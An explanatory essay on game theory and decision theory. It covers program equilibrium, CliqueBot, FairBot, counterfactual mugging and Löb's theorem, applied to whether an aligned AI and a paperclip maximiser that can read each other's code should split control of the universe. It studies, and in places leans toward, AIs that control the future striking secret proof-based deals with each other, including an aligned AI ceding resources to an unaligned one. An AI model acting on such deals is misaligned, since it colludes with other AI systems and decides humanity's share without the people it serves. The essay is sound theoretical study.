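# Cooperation between an aligned and an unaligned AI that know each other's source code

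## Games between programs that can read each other

An aligned AI pursues what humanity values. An unaligned AI pursues something else; the standard example is a paperclip maximiser, which values only the number of paperclips. If either AI might gain control of the future, both could prefer a deal that guarantees each a share of it to a gamble on all or nothing. No court would enforce such a deal, but the AIs might be able to enforce it themselves if they know each other's source code, the instructions that determine how a program behaves. Each could then make its own side of the deal depend on what the other would do.

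The idea draws on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and decision theory, the study of what a single agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. It starts from a small game in which two players who both reason correctly do worse than they could.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the prison story and the name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The police hold two accomplices in separate cells. Without knowing the other's choice, each must either stay silent (cooperate with the other prisoner) or testify against the other (defect). In the payoffs below, a higher number means an outcome the player prefers, and the first number in each pair is for the player whose choices label the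 rows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

As the table shows, defecting brings 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other player defects. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so it dominates cooperation, and a player doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. Yet both players end up with 0 when both could have had 2, because each act of defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3.

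Playing the game many times can help players cooperate, because they can punish a defection in later rounds. But two AIs that divide the future do so only once, so the one-shot game is the relevant one here.

In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that the prison story is flawed because readers are supposed to imagine themselves as wholly selfish and can't. They still care about the accomplice's three years in prison, so people new to the puzzle often feel that the prisoners should just be decent to each other. He therefore replaced the accomplice with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension. In his version, four billion people have a fatal disease, and the substance that cures it is also good for making paperclips. Humanity and the maximiser can get the substance only by working together, and each has one chance to grab extra, which destroys some of it. If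 neither grabs extra, two billion people live and the maximiser gains two paperclips. If only humanity does, three billion people live and the maximiser gains no paperclips. If only the maximiser does, nobody lives and it gains three paperclips. If both do, one billion people live and the maximiser gains one paperclip.

The players rank the outcomes in the same order as in the table above, so both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but now hardly anyone feels inclined to be fair. Giving up a billion lives so that something without feelings can have two more paperclips seems plainly wrong, and the maximiser cares no more about the lives than people do about the paperclips.

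Robin Hanson, an economist, objected in the comments that payoffs already include, by definition, whatever a player feels about the other. That is correct, and the example matters because its payoffs stay the same after those feelings are counted. In the ordinary version, enough sympathy removes the dilemma. With the payoffs in the table, a player that adds a fraction *w* of the other's payoff to its own gains 1 − 3*w* by defecting, so it cooperates if it cares about the other more than one third as much as about itself. For a paperclip maximiser facing humanity, *w* is zero, so any agreement between an aligned and an unaligned AI has to hold without sympathy.

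### Programs as players

One old argument for cooperating doesn't require the players to care about each other. Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist, suggested in 1966 that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. The players must then either both cooperate or both defect, and both cooperating is better. But the argument depends entirely on the meaning of "rational", which nobody had defined for such games.

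*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) replaced the players with computer programs. Howard credited the basic idea to Ken Binmore, who had proposed studying players that wear a complete numerical encoding of themselves on their foreheads, although Binmore thought cooperation in the game was irrational. In Howard's imagined tournament, a program never recognises an individual opponent, but it receives the opponent's code before it moves.

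If two programs each try to predict the other by running its code, each simulates the other simulating it, without end. Howard avoided this with a program he called MIRROR, which compares the opponent's code with its own instead of running it. MIRROR cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. He ran a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five copies of a program that always defects, in which each of the ten played every other once. With the payoffs used here, each MIRROR earns 8 points, all from its four games with other copies of MIRROR, and each defector earns 0.

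A program can't recognize a copy of itself by storing its own full text, because it would have to store the stored text too, and so on. Howard solved this by writing the program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's first part matches the quoted text and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes. Howard printed a working version in BASIC. Just before publication, he learned that R. P. McAfee had found the same result in an unpublished 1984 article.

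Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, turned the construction into a general theory. In a program game the players do not choose actions. Each submits a program, the program receives the other player's program as input, and it returns an action; the payoffs come from the original game. Recent work also uses the name "open-source game", for instance *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). Write run(*p*, *q*) for the action that program *p* returns after reading *q*. If player 1 submits *p* and player 2 submits *q*, player 1 receives

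U₁(*p*, *q*) = u₁(run(*p*, *q*), run(*q*, *p*)),

where u₁ is player 1's payoff in the original game, and player 2's payoff U₂ follows the same pattern. A pair (*p*\*, *q*\*) is a program equilibrium if U₁(*p*, *q*\*) ≤ U₁(*p*\*, *q*\*) for every program *p* that player 1 could submit instead, and likewise for player 2. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. The definition presupposes that every permitted program stops and returns an action against every other, a condition that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, state explicitly.

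The exact-copy program, which later writers call CliqueBot or IsMeBot, gives the simplest example of cooperation. If both players submit it, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Nobody gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once and the players care nothing for each other. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, because it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

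Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a pair of fixed actions is a Nash equilibrium in the original game, it remains an equilibrium when players submit programs. Two programs that always defect are therefore in equilibrium, just as two CliqueBots are, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can support any payoffs that the players' strategies, including randomised ones, can produce, provided each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. In the table above, that minimum is 0. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 tosses a coin to decide, player 1 averages 0.5 and player 2 averages 2.5. This unequal arrangement can also be an equilibrium if both players submit the same program, which assigns each its role and defects against anyone who submits a different one.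 Program equilibrium explains how a bargain could hold once the parties have settled on it, but doesn't determine its terms.

### What one added comment does

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores, to CliqueBot's source code is enough to end the cooperation. The altered program would behave identically on every input, but its text is different, so the original defects against it. If the altered program tests for its own new text, it defects as well, and both players' payoffs drop from 2 to 0. Writing one program in Python and the other in C++ has the same effect, as do extra spaces, which Howard had already noticed.

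CliqueBot therefore depends on designers agreeing on its exact text before the game. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Designers can give each program a list of acceptable partners, but then they must foresee every partner worth including.

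The difficulty looks worse for an aligned and an unaligned AI, since programs with different goals can hardly be identical throughout. Howard's answer was that a program can ignore most of the opponent's code and compare only the subroutine that handles the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs could then recognise the shared subroutine even if they differed in everything else, including their goals. He also noted that one can write two different programs, each of which recognises the other but not itself. So the method doesn't require the players to be the same agent, or even alike. But a stray comment in the subroutine would still make the comparison fail. The rest of the opponent's code also might not use the subroutine, a risk that comparing whole programs avoids.

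Most later papers try to solve this problem by having programs judge an opponent by its behaviour instead of the wording of its code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) constructs programs that cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will cooperate, even if their source code differs.

### Deciding without causing

A programmer has an ordinary causal reason to submit CliqueBot, since the other program will read CliqueBot's code and respond to it. But when an AI is already running and has to act, the other side may have read its code long ago, and the AI's decision cannot change what the other side read. Critch observes that in such games a program decides to cooperate after the events through which it benefits from that decision.

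Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other but act on what they can work out about each other. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate it in *Functional Decision Theory* with a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and know that they reason identically. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither choice influences the other, but the two must match, just as two working calculators on opposite sides of the world must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048.

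Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent should use such a link. *Causal decision theory* recommends the act that would cause the best results, holding fixed everything the act cannot influence. Its followers defect against the twin and collect $1,000 each. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that gives the best evidence of good results, whether or not it causes them. Cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too, so its followers cooperate. *Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, treats the decision as the output of a procedure that may be running, or may have a faithful model, in several places at once. It recommends the output with the best consequences across all of them, which here is also cooperation. *Updateless decision theory*, which goes back to a proposal by Wei Dai, recommends following the policy that looked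 best before the agent learned which situation it was in.

Unlike the twin, a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging separates the last three. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagines Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what anyone would do. Omega tosses a fair coin, and it comes up tails. Omega then asks you for $100 and explains that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You will not meet Omega again, and you had no chance to commit in advance.

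A causal decision theorist refuses. The coin has landed, and handing over $100 causes nothing except the loss of $100. An evidential decision theorist refuses as well, because given that the coin shows tails, paying is simply news of being $100 poorer. An updateless agent looks at the matter from before the toss, when a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, and so it pays. Functional decision theory needs a little more care. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent selects a whole policy, that is, a rule linking each possible observation to an action. If the agent evaluates policies from before the toss, it pays too. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists the answer of Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory as undefined.

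Decision theorists disagree about whether paying is rational or just loses $100 for nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this general style of choice with an argument from commitment. Anyone who knew of the offer in advance would gladly sign a contract to pay, and if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to act as though one had. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the premise but reject the conclusion. They hold that an agent may rationally wish to bind its later self, and that the later self may rationally refuse if it is unbound. The two sides disagree about whether to judge an act from the agent's present standpoint or from the standpoint at which its policy was profitable, and more calculation won't settle that.

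A reader of Nesov's essay raised a different objection by inventing No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to precisely those people who would have refused to pay Omega. If you expect to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about one third. An updateless agent must take No-mega into account even after Omega has turned up, because it ranks policies by the odds as they stood beforehand.

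### Both AIs running, or only one

Writers on cooperation between AIs use the same vocabulary for two settings, and an argument that works in one can fail in the other. In the first, which includes Howard's tournament, Tennenholtz's game and Yudkowsky's dilemma with the maximiser, both parties exist and act. Each receives something from the other in the same history, and a player who replaces CliqueBot with a program that defects gets 0 instead of 2 in that history. A designer who considers only ordinary cause and effect can therefore want an AI that cooperates on these terms.

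In another possible case, only one of the AIs ever runs. The other is a design that somebody could have built, and the AI in control can read or reconstruct its source code. CliqueBot's test still works, because comparing the source code of two programs doesn't require both to be running. But the AI in control gets nothing in return for cooperating. It gives up resources it already holds to serve the values of an AI that can neither reward nor punish it, like the person whom Omega asks for $100. The thought experiment with two AIs and one coin has this form.

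One can still describe such a case as a program game by counting payoffs across branches, where a branch is a history in which one particular AI gains control. Suppose each AI has an even chance of control, and sharing lowers the payoff by 2 under the controlling AI's values and raises it by 6 under the other's. Before anyone knows which AI will run, a policy of sharing loses an AI 1 on average and gains the other 3, exactly the trade-off in the prisoner's dilemma above. Two CliqueBots are then in equilibrium by the same proof as before. But the equilibrium is between policies judged in advance. An AI in control that is free to reconsider would lose 2 by sharing and gain nothing in its own branch. It keeps everything if it reasons causally or evidentially from there, but shares if it is updateless.

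## One coin, two AIs and a bargain over the future

In *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* (2017), Linda Linsefors describes a computer scientist, Alice, who has worked out how to build a superintelligent AI and how to align one with human values. Her computer holds two files, one that would grow into an aligned AI and one that would grow into a paperclip maximiser. The two AIs differ only in their goals, so they use the same decision procedure. Alice tosses a coin, intending to start the aligned AI on heads and the maximiser on tails. It comes up heads, and she starts the aligned AI. Some years later, that AI learns about the toss and the other file. Linsefors asks whether it should cooperate with a maximiser that never ran, and what the various decision theories recommend.

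The LessWrong forum user cousin_it replied that of course it should, provided that each AI knows the other's source code. Under his deal, whichever AI gains control turns 60% of the universe into paperclips and leaves 40% to humanity. Each side thereby swaps an even chance of getting everything for a guaranteed share. He assumed that both AIs already know of a single best deal, which sets aside the problem of choosing one, and he proposed that each AI keep its side of the deal only if it can prove that the other would too.

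### When both sides gain

Let *p* be the chance that Alice starts the aligned AI, and let u(*x*) be the value humanity places on a fraction *x* of the universe, with u(0) = 0. Suppose that humanity gets the same share *s* in every branch. Without a deal, humanity gets everything with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, which is worth *p*·u(1) on average. With the deal it gets *s* for certain, so it gains if

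u(*s*) > *p*·u(1).

For the maximiser, twice as many paperclips are twice as good. It expects a fraction 1 − *p* of the universe without the deal and gets 1 − *s* with it, so it gains if *s* < *p*.

A deal needs a share *s* that satisfies both conditions. If u rises smoothly, such a share exists exactly when u(*p*) > *p*·u(1), meaning humanity prefers a guaranteed fraction *p* of the universe to a chance *p* of getting all of it. If u(*x*) = √*x* and *p* = 0.5, humanity gains from any *s* above 0.25 and the maximiser gains from any *s* below 0.5, so cousin_it's 40% suits both. If humanity's value is linear, like the maximiser's, no deal exists, because humanity needs *s* to be above *p* and the maximiser needs it to be below *p*.

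The next table shows what each side can expect from the 60/40 deal before the toss, again using the square root and a fair coin. The first number in each pair is humanity's average value, and the second is the average fraction of the universe that becomes paperclips.

| | Maximiser would share | Maximiser would keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned AI would share** | 0.63, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.80 |
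| **Aligned AI would keep everything** | 0.82, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.50 |

This is again a prisoner's dilemma, so each AI needs a way to share only if the other would. That is why cousin_it required them to know each other's code.

The two AIs don't have to leave humanity the same share. Suppose the aligned AI gives a fraction *g* of its universe to paperclips, and the maximiser gives a fraction *r* of its universe to humanity. The maximiser gains if

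*p*·*g* > (1 − *p*)·*r*,

and humanity gains if *p*·u(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)·u(*r*) > *p*·u(1). In the 60/40 deal *g* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.4, but far smaller exchanges can also benefit both. With a fair coin and the square root, an aligned AI that gives up 20% comes out ahead if humanity gets more than about 1.1% in return, and the maximiser comes out ahead if it pays less than 20%. A commenter on Linsefors's post pictured a modest exchange of this sort, in which the aligned AI builds vaults full of paperclips wherever it has surplus aluminium, and the maximiser preserves semi-autonomous human cities among its mountains of paperclips.

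The terms get worse for humanity as *p* falls. If *p* is 0.1, the maximiser will give up *r* nine times as often as it receives *g*, so it wants *g* to be more than nine times *r*. An aligned AI that offered half its universe could then get at most 5.6% of the maximiser's. With square-root value that would still be a good trade, since anything above about 0.1% outweighs the expected loss. With linear value, humanity gains only if (1 − *p*)·*r* > *p*·*g*, which is the reverse of the maximiser's condition, so no choice of shares benefits both sides.

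### Does each extra galaxy matter less?

So if both AIs would control equally useful universes, a deal requires at least one side to have diminishing returns, meaning that each further part of the universe adds less value than the part before. The standard paperclip maximiser doesn't have them, so the case for the bargain depends on whether humanity does.

In his reply to Linsefors, cousin_it called humans risk-averse. A reader objected that risk aversion is a bug, and that people would serve their own values better if they could remove it from themselves. If that were right, an aligned AI might have no reason to insure humanity against losing the toss. But cousin_it meant only that resources have diminishing returns. He gave the example of someone who will starve without bread and would also like a circus ticket, each of which costs a dollar. This person prefers a guaranteed dollar to a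 60% chance of two dollars and a 40% chance of nothing, even though the gamble averages $1.20. Judging by their present values, they would also refuse an operation that made them indifferent to such risks, because it could lead them to starve. He expected most values as complicated as ours to give resources diminishing returns, because the most important needs are met first.

Another commenter distinguished this from a real inconsistency. Some people prefer €100 for certain to a 99% chance of €105, but also prefer a 66% chance of €105 to a 67% chance of €100. The first preference implies that €100 is worth more than 99% as much to them as €105, and the second implies less than about 98.5%. No way of valuing money fits both, and others can exploit a person who chooses like this. The bargain requires only the attitude of the person buying bread, not inconsistent preferences like these.

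One reader also denied that averages should guide a decision that comes up only once, as Alice's toss does. The standard answer is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some measure of value. Those conditions don't require the gamble to be repeated.

A harder problem is that human values may not have diminishing returns. Nate Soares, co-author of *Functional Decision Theory*, guesses that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, because people can have more fun together than apart. That would give humanity increasing returns. With u(*x*) = *x*² and a fair coin, for example, humanity would need at least 71% of the universe in every branch, while the maximiser would concede less than half.

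Company clearly matters when the choice is between two people in one room and one person in each of two rooms. It is much less plausible that company matters for trillions of people, since each could meet only a tiny fraction of the others anyway. If two trillion people were split into two groups of a trillion, they would lose very little. This removes the argument for increasing returns, but it doesn't show that returns diminish. If what matters is how many people live good lives, twice the resources might be twice as good, and then there is nothing to gain from a bargain.

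Human values could also be mixed. Suppose that survival in a branch, at any scale, is worth a fifth as much as having everything there, and that the rest of the value grows in proportion to resources, so that u(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.8*x* for any *x* above zero. With a fair coin, equal-share deals then work for any *s* between 0.375 and 0.5. Under an unequal deal, the maximiser could give humanity only the tiny share it needs to survive and receive up to a quarter of the universe in the other branch. Humanity would mostly be insuring itself against extinction, which seems to me the most believable version of the bargain.

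### Paying after the coin has landed

These sums all describe prospects before the coin toss, but Linsefors's aligned AI decides afterwards, when it already holds the whole universe and the maximiser is only a file that nobody ran. If the value it gets is the square root of its share, keeping everything gives it 1 and honouring the 60/40 deal gives it 0.63.

The decision theories part ways over what the AI should do with its knowledge that the coin came up heads. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express each theory as a formula for the quantity an agent should maximise:

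- causal: E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), *Obs*]
- evidential: E[*U* | *D* = *d*, *Obs*]
- functional: E[*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)]

Here E[*U* | …] is the average utility given what follows the bar, *D* is the decision, and *Obs* is what the agent has observed. *D* = *d* treats the decision as evidence, while the "do" treats it as a change imposed from outside. *D̃* is the rule that determines the agent's decision. The functional formula leaves out *Obs*.

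For the aligned AI, *Obs* includes heads, so causal and evidential reasoners keep everything, just as they refuse to pay Omega. An evidential reasoner can treat its own sharing as a sign that the maximiser, which decides by the same procedure, would have shared too, but this gives it no reason to share once it has ruled out tails. A functional reasoner compares rules without taking heads as given. Humanity averages 0.63 if both AIs follow a rule of sharing and 0.5 if both follow a rule of keeping everything, so the AI shares. A commenter on Linsefors's post tentatively reached the same conclusions.

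MacDermott and colleagues work through a similar case called Transparent Newcomb. An agent sees two transparent boxes, one of which holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the other if and only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing the million, would take that box alone. Causal and evidential reasoners who see the million take both boxes, since the money is already there. A functional reasoner takes only the million. The paper attributes this to the functional theory ignoring what the agent observes rather than to its unusual view of causation, since a causal reasoner who also ignored observations would take one box too. The coin problem requires a greater sacrifice, because an aligned AI that shares gets nothing back in its own branch, while an agent that leaves the $1,000 still gets a million.

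Another commenter doubted that even functional decision theory would recommend sharing, arguing that an AI that rewarded cooperation in other branches wouldn't be a paperclip maximiser. The reply was that "paperclip maximiser" describes what an AI values, not how it decides. An AI that wants only paperclips can still share if that brings more paperclips on average. The commenter accepted this, but sharing helps humanity only if the maximiser would share too. If it would have kept everything regardless, a policy of sharing lowers humanity's average from 0.5 to 0.32.

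Ignoring what you know can also help in more ordinary settings. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which a player draws a high or a low card, may show it, and wants to keep a high card secret. If she always shows low cards, her refusal to show a card reveals that it is high. A player who considers only the card she has drawn will still show a low one, because doing so seems harmless. An updateless player can keep the secret because she chooses one policy for both cards. *Embedded Agency* adds that updateless reasoning makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

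Alice's AI had no earlier self that could have foreseen the toss. A commenter on Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) suggested that agents need only a shared state of knowledge to coordinate, and that they can reach one now by setting aside whatever they don't have in common. Alice's two AIs would set aside which of them is in control. Each would work out the best joint plan from everything else, then do what the plan requires of the AI in its position. The AIs could do this calculation without any past agreement, but that doesn't show that an AI in control has a reason to do it.

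### Whether the other branch counts

Even with updateless reasoning, the AIs will reach a deal only if each cares about what happens in the branch it doesn't control. One commenter on *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* argued that an aligned AI focused on the universe it is in has no reason to waste half of it on paperclips, whereas one that wants to help people in a universe where the maximiser took over should cooperate. If the aligned AI gives no weight to humanity's fate on tails, then even before the toss, sharing is worth *p*·u(*s*), which is always less than the *p*·u(1) it gets from keeping everything. The same holds for a maximiser that counts only the paperclips in its own branch.

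It isn't obvious that an aligned AI would have such values. Before the toss, the people alive would care about both outcomes, because either could be their future. After heads, they are safe, and the deal would have them give up more than half the universe for protection against something that didn't happen. "Aligned" could describe an AI that does what they want now, which might refuse the deal, or one that does what they would have wanted before the toss, which might agree to it.

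The situation changes if the coin really lands both ways. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a coin governed by a quantum event does so, in branches that no longer affect each other. An AI that sees heads then learns which branch it is in, but the tails branch still exists. There are people in that branch, and the maximiser there decides whether they live. An evidential reasoner that cares about them has a reason to share even if it isn't updateless, because its own sharing is evidence that the maximiser shares too. A causal reasoner still keeps everything. Nesov ruled out this argument for sharing in *Counterfactual Mugging* by stipulating a coin that lands the same way in nearly all quantum worlds. Linsefors doesn't specify what kind of coin Alice tosses.

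If both branches are real, it also matters whether returns diminish within each branch or across the total. With a fair coin and no deal, humanity gets all of one universe and none of the other, which is half of the two combined. The 60/40 deal reduces this to 40%. If humanity cares about its total across both, the deal is a loss, however quickly returns diminish. It is a gain only if returns diminish within each branch, so that going from nothing to 40% in one is worth more than going from 40% to everything in the other. Someone who wants people in every branch to have enough would accept the deal, but someone who wants as many good lives as possible in total probably wouldn't.

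### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Wei Dai's problem replaces the coin with a calculation. You are a paperclip maximiser, and Omega tells you it has computed the millionth digit of pi and found it odd. It therefore created a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and put you in control. If the digit had been even, it would have created a universe that can produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and put a staple maximiser in control. You check the digit and confirm that it is odd. A staple maximiser then asks you to hand over your universe, because before you knew the digit you would have wanted a deal in which each of you gives the other control.

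The deal would certainly have looked good then. It offers a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰, and it improves the staple maximiser's prospects by the same factor of ten billion. Both sides gain because each would control a universe better suited to the other's goal. Diminishing returns play no part, since both have linear values.

But an odd digit of pi, unlike a coin that landed heads, could not have turned out otherwise. A win for the staple maximiser would contradict arithmetic, so no quantum world contains one. A commenter explained the difference by saying that you may learn where you are from an observation, while you can learn what exists from an abstract fact. On this view, a maximiser that knows the digit should keep everything, because the prize of 10²⁰ paperclips goes only to a loser, it knows that it didn't lose, and the actual loser has nothing to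 offer it.

Dai replied by moving the choice earlier. Suppose Omega describes the arrangement before you can compute the digit, and offers to replace you with an AI that would later hand over control. Accepting seems right, since it enormously raises the expected number of paperclips. But if you accept, you endorse the same behaviour that looks foolish once you know the digit. The commenter who had argued for keeping everything wavered, then admitted to no longer knowing how to decide such cases.

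*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) makes the same point about programmers. Someone who gives even odds on the digit today would probably want to write an algorithm that pays later, even when it sees a proof of the answer. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) illustrates the resulting conflict with a counterfactual mugging whose coin is a digit of pi. A weak agent that can't compute the digit should pay, and a smart agent to which the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But if the weak agent writes the smart one, it will want the smart one to pay.

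The proposed solution is a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that an AI inherits from creators who couldn't compute the answers. The AI gives weight to several mathematical theories, some of which may be inconsistent, such as ordinary arithmetic plus the claim that the billionth digit of pi is even. It estimates the results of its options by sampling random valid proofs within those theories. It also chooses which program to run next instead of choosing an action directly, so if someone offers it a simple bet on the digit, it can pick a program that computes the digit before betting. In the mugging, it picks a program that pays. The *Notes* present this as an idea that seems to work, but don't claim that the right decision theory will look like it.

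An inherited prior also gives one answer to Dai's question of how far to take this reasoning. If an AI should honour deals it would have made before it knew the millionth digit of pi, he asked, what about deals it would have made before it knew that the first digit is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2? The *Notes* would have an AI set aside only the facts its creators couldn't calculate. That works for Alice's two files, which have the same creator. For two AIs from different laboratories, those facts might differ, and the AIs could then disagree about which deals they would have made.

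In practice, a coin toss is unlikely to decide whether a powerful AI is aligned. That may depend partly on which alignment methods can work at all, which could be more like an unknown digit of pi than a toss. An aligned AI might later prove that its designers' method was bound to succeed and so could never have produced a maximiser. But chance can still affect which method the designers choose. One commenter on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* noted that if Omega uses a quantum coin to select which digit to check, you should cooperate after all, because other branches check other digits and some of those are even. Similarly, if an accident led the designers to a method that works, there are other histories in which they chose one that fails, and the aligned AI has a possible trading partner there.

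## How proofs can bind both sides

The bargain requires that neither AI give the other's values the agreed share of the universe unless the other would do the same. The AIs can't check this by running each other's code, because that leads to the endless simulation that Howard's MIRROR avoids. In cousin_it's reply to *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, each AI instead looks for a mathematical proof about the two programs and gives the share only if it finds one. Like CliqueBot's comparison of texts, this works even if the other AI is only a file on Alice's computer.

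### One sentence about two programs

Let A stand for "the aligned AI pays", B for "the unaligned AI pays", and S for "A if and only if B". A and B describe what each program would do if it gained control, so both can be true even though only one AI runs. Under cousin_it's rule, an AI pays if it can prove S in fewer than a million steps, and otherwise keeps everything.

Write □S for "the search finds a proof of S" and ↔ for "if and only if". The argument then takes five lines:

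1. A ↔ □S, because that is how the aligned AI's program works.
2. B ↔ □S, because that is how the unaligned AI's program works.
3. A ↔ B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. Line 3 is S, so lines 1 to 3 prove S.
5. Both searches find a proof, and both AIs pay.

The search limit only has to be high enough to allow a proof of this kind, including the steps that derive lines 1 and 2 from the code.

The original comment credits the result to a bounded variant of Löb's theorem, explained below, but these five lines don't use it. Both AIs search for the same sentence, in the same proof system, up to the same limit, so they must get the same answer, and S is just the statement that they do. Alice's two AIs run the same search because they differ only in their goals. This is close to Howard's suggestion of comparing only the subroutines that play the game, but a proof can also show that two differently written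 searches always give the same answer, so a stray comment in the code does no harm.

Both AIs benefit if S is provable, because a proof makes them share. The comment also claims that they would benefit if S were true, which isn't quite right, because S is also true of two AIs that both keep everything.

The proof only lets an AI that is willing to pay on these terms recognise another such AI. It doesn't give an AI a reason to pay once the coin has landed.

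### Where Löb's theorem comes in

Suppose instead that the AIs come from different laboratories, and that one stops searching after a million steps and the other after two million. The second AI finds every proof that the first finds. But someone who wants to prove S must also rule out the case where the shortest proof falls between the two limits, because only the second AI would find it. The programs' definitions alone don't rule out that case.

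A 2010 forum post by cousin_it, *AI cooperation in practice*, dealt with this harder case. Its two programs both look for a proof that they will give the same answer, but they may use different proof systems and limits. For example, one could be an AI built by humans and the other an AI built by extraterrestrials. cousin_it's solution, posted on the site's wiki, adapts the proof of Löb's theorem, which M. H. Löb published in 1955.

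Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can handle basic arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system proves "if P is provable in this system, then P", it also proves P. Surprisingly, this means a consistent system can't prove that statement for every P, even though the statement seems to say only that the system's proofs are reliable. If it proved the statement for "0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

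The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put it into words for the case of two cooperating agents: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." In symbols, with □ for "provable" and → for "implies", the steps are:

1. Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P), by construction.
2. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P). If Ψ is provable, so is the right-hand side of line 1, and anyone who could also prove □Ψ could then prove P.
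3. □Ψ → □□Ψ, because the system can check a proof and confirm that it is one.
4. □Ψ → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □P → P, which is the assumption of the theorem.
6. □Ψ → P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. Ψ, because line 6 is what Ψ claims.
8. □Ψ, because lines 1 to 7 are a proof of Ψ.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

For the two mismatched AIs, let □S mean that both can prove S. If both can prove S, both pay, which makes S true. So □S → S, and each system can prove this by inspecting the code. By Löb's theorem, S is then true, and both AIs pay. The wiki proof uses the same argument with a length limit on each step. It requires both proof systems to be strong enough, but they don't have to be the same.

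### Paying on proof that the other pays

A more natural rule is to cooperate if and only if you can prove that the other side cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program that follows this rule FairBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell study a version with a limited proof search, called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

Two FairBots give A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, so neither program's action can be settled separately. The aligned AI might seem to need a proof that the unaligned AI has a proof that the aligned AI has a proof, and so on, which no finite search could find. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the searches would fail and both programs would defect.

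They were wrong. Barasz and colleagues derive mutual cooperation as follows, where ∧ means "and":

1. □A → B and □B → A, from the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So a proof that both AIs pay exists. Each AI can extract from it a proof that the other pays, so each pays. The infinite chain never arises, because Ψ, a single sentence that refers to itself, replaces it.

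Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues consider CUPOD, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If "both defect" replaces "both pay" in the five lines above, the same reasoning proves that two CUPODs with large enough search limits defect against each other. Two AIs that pay unless they can prove the other will refuse would therefore both refuse. For the bargain to hold, each AI has to refuse unless it can prove that the other will pay.

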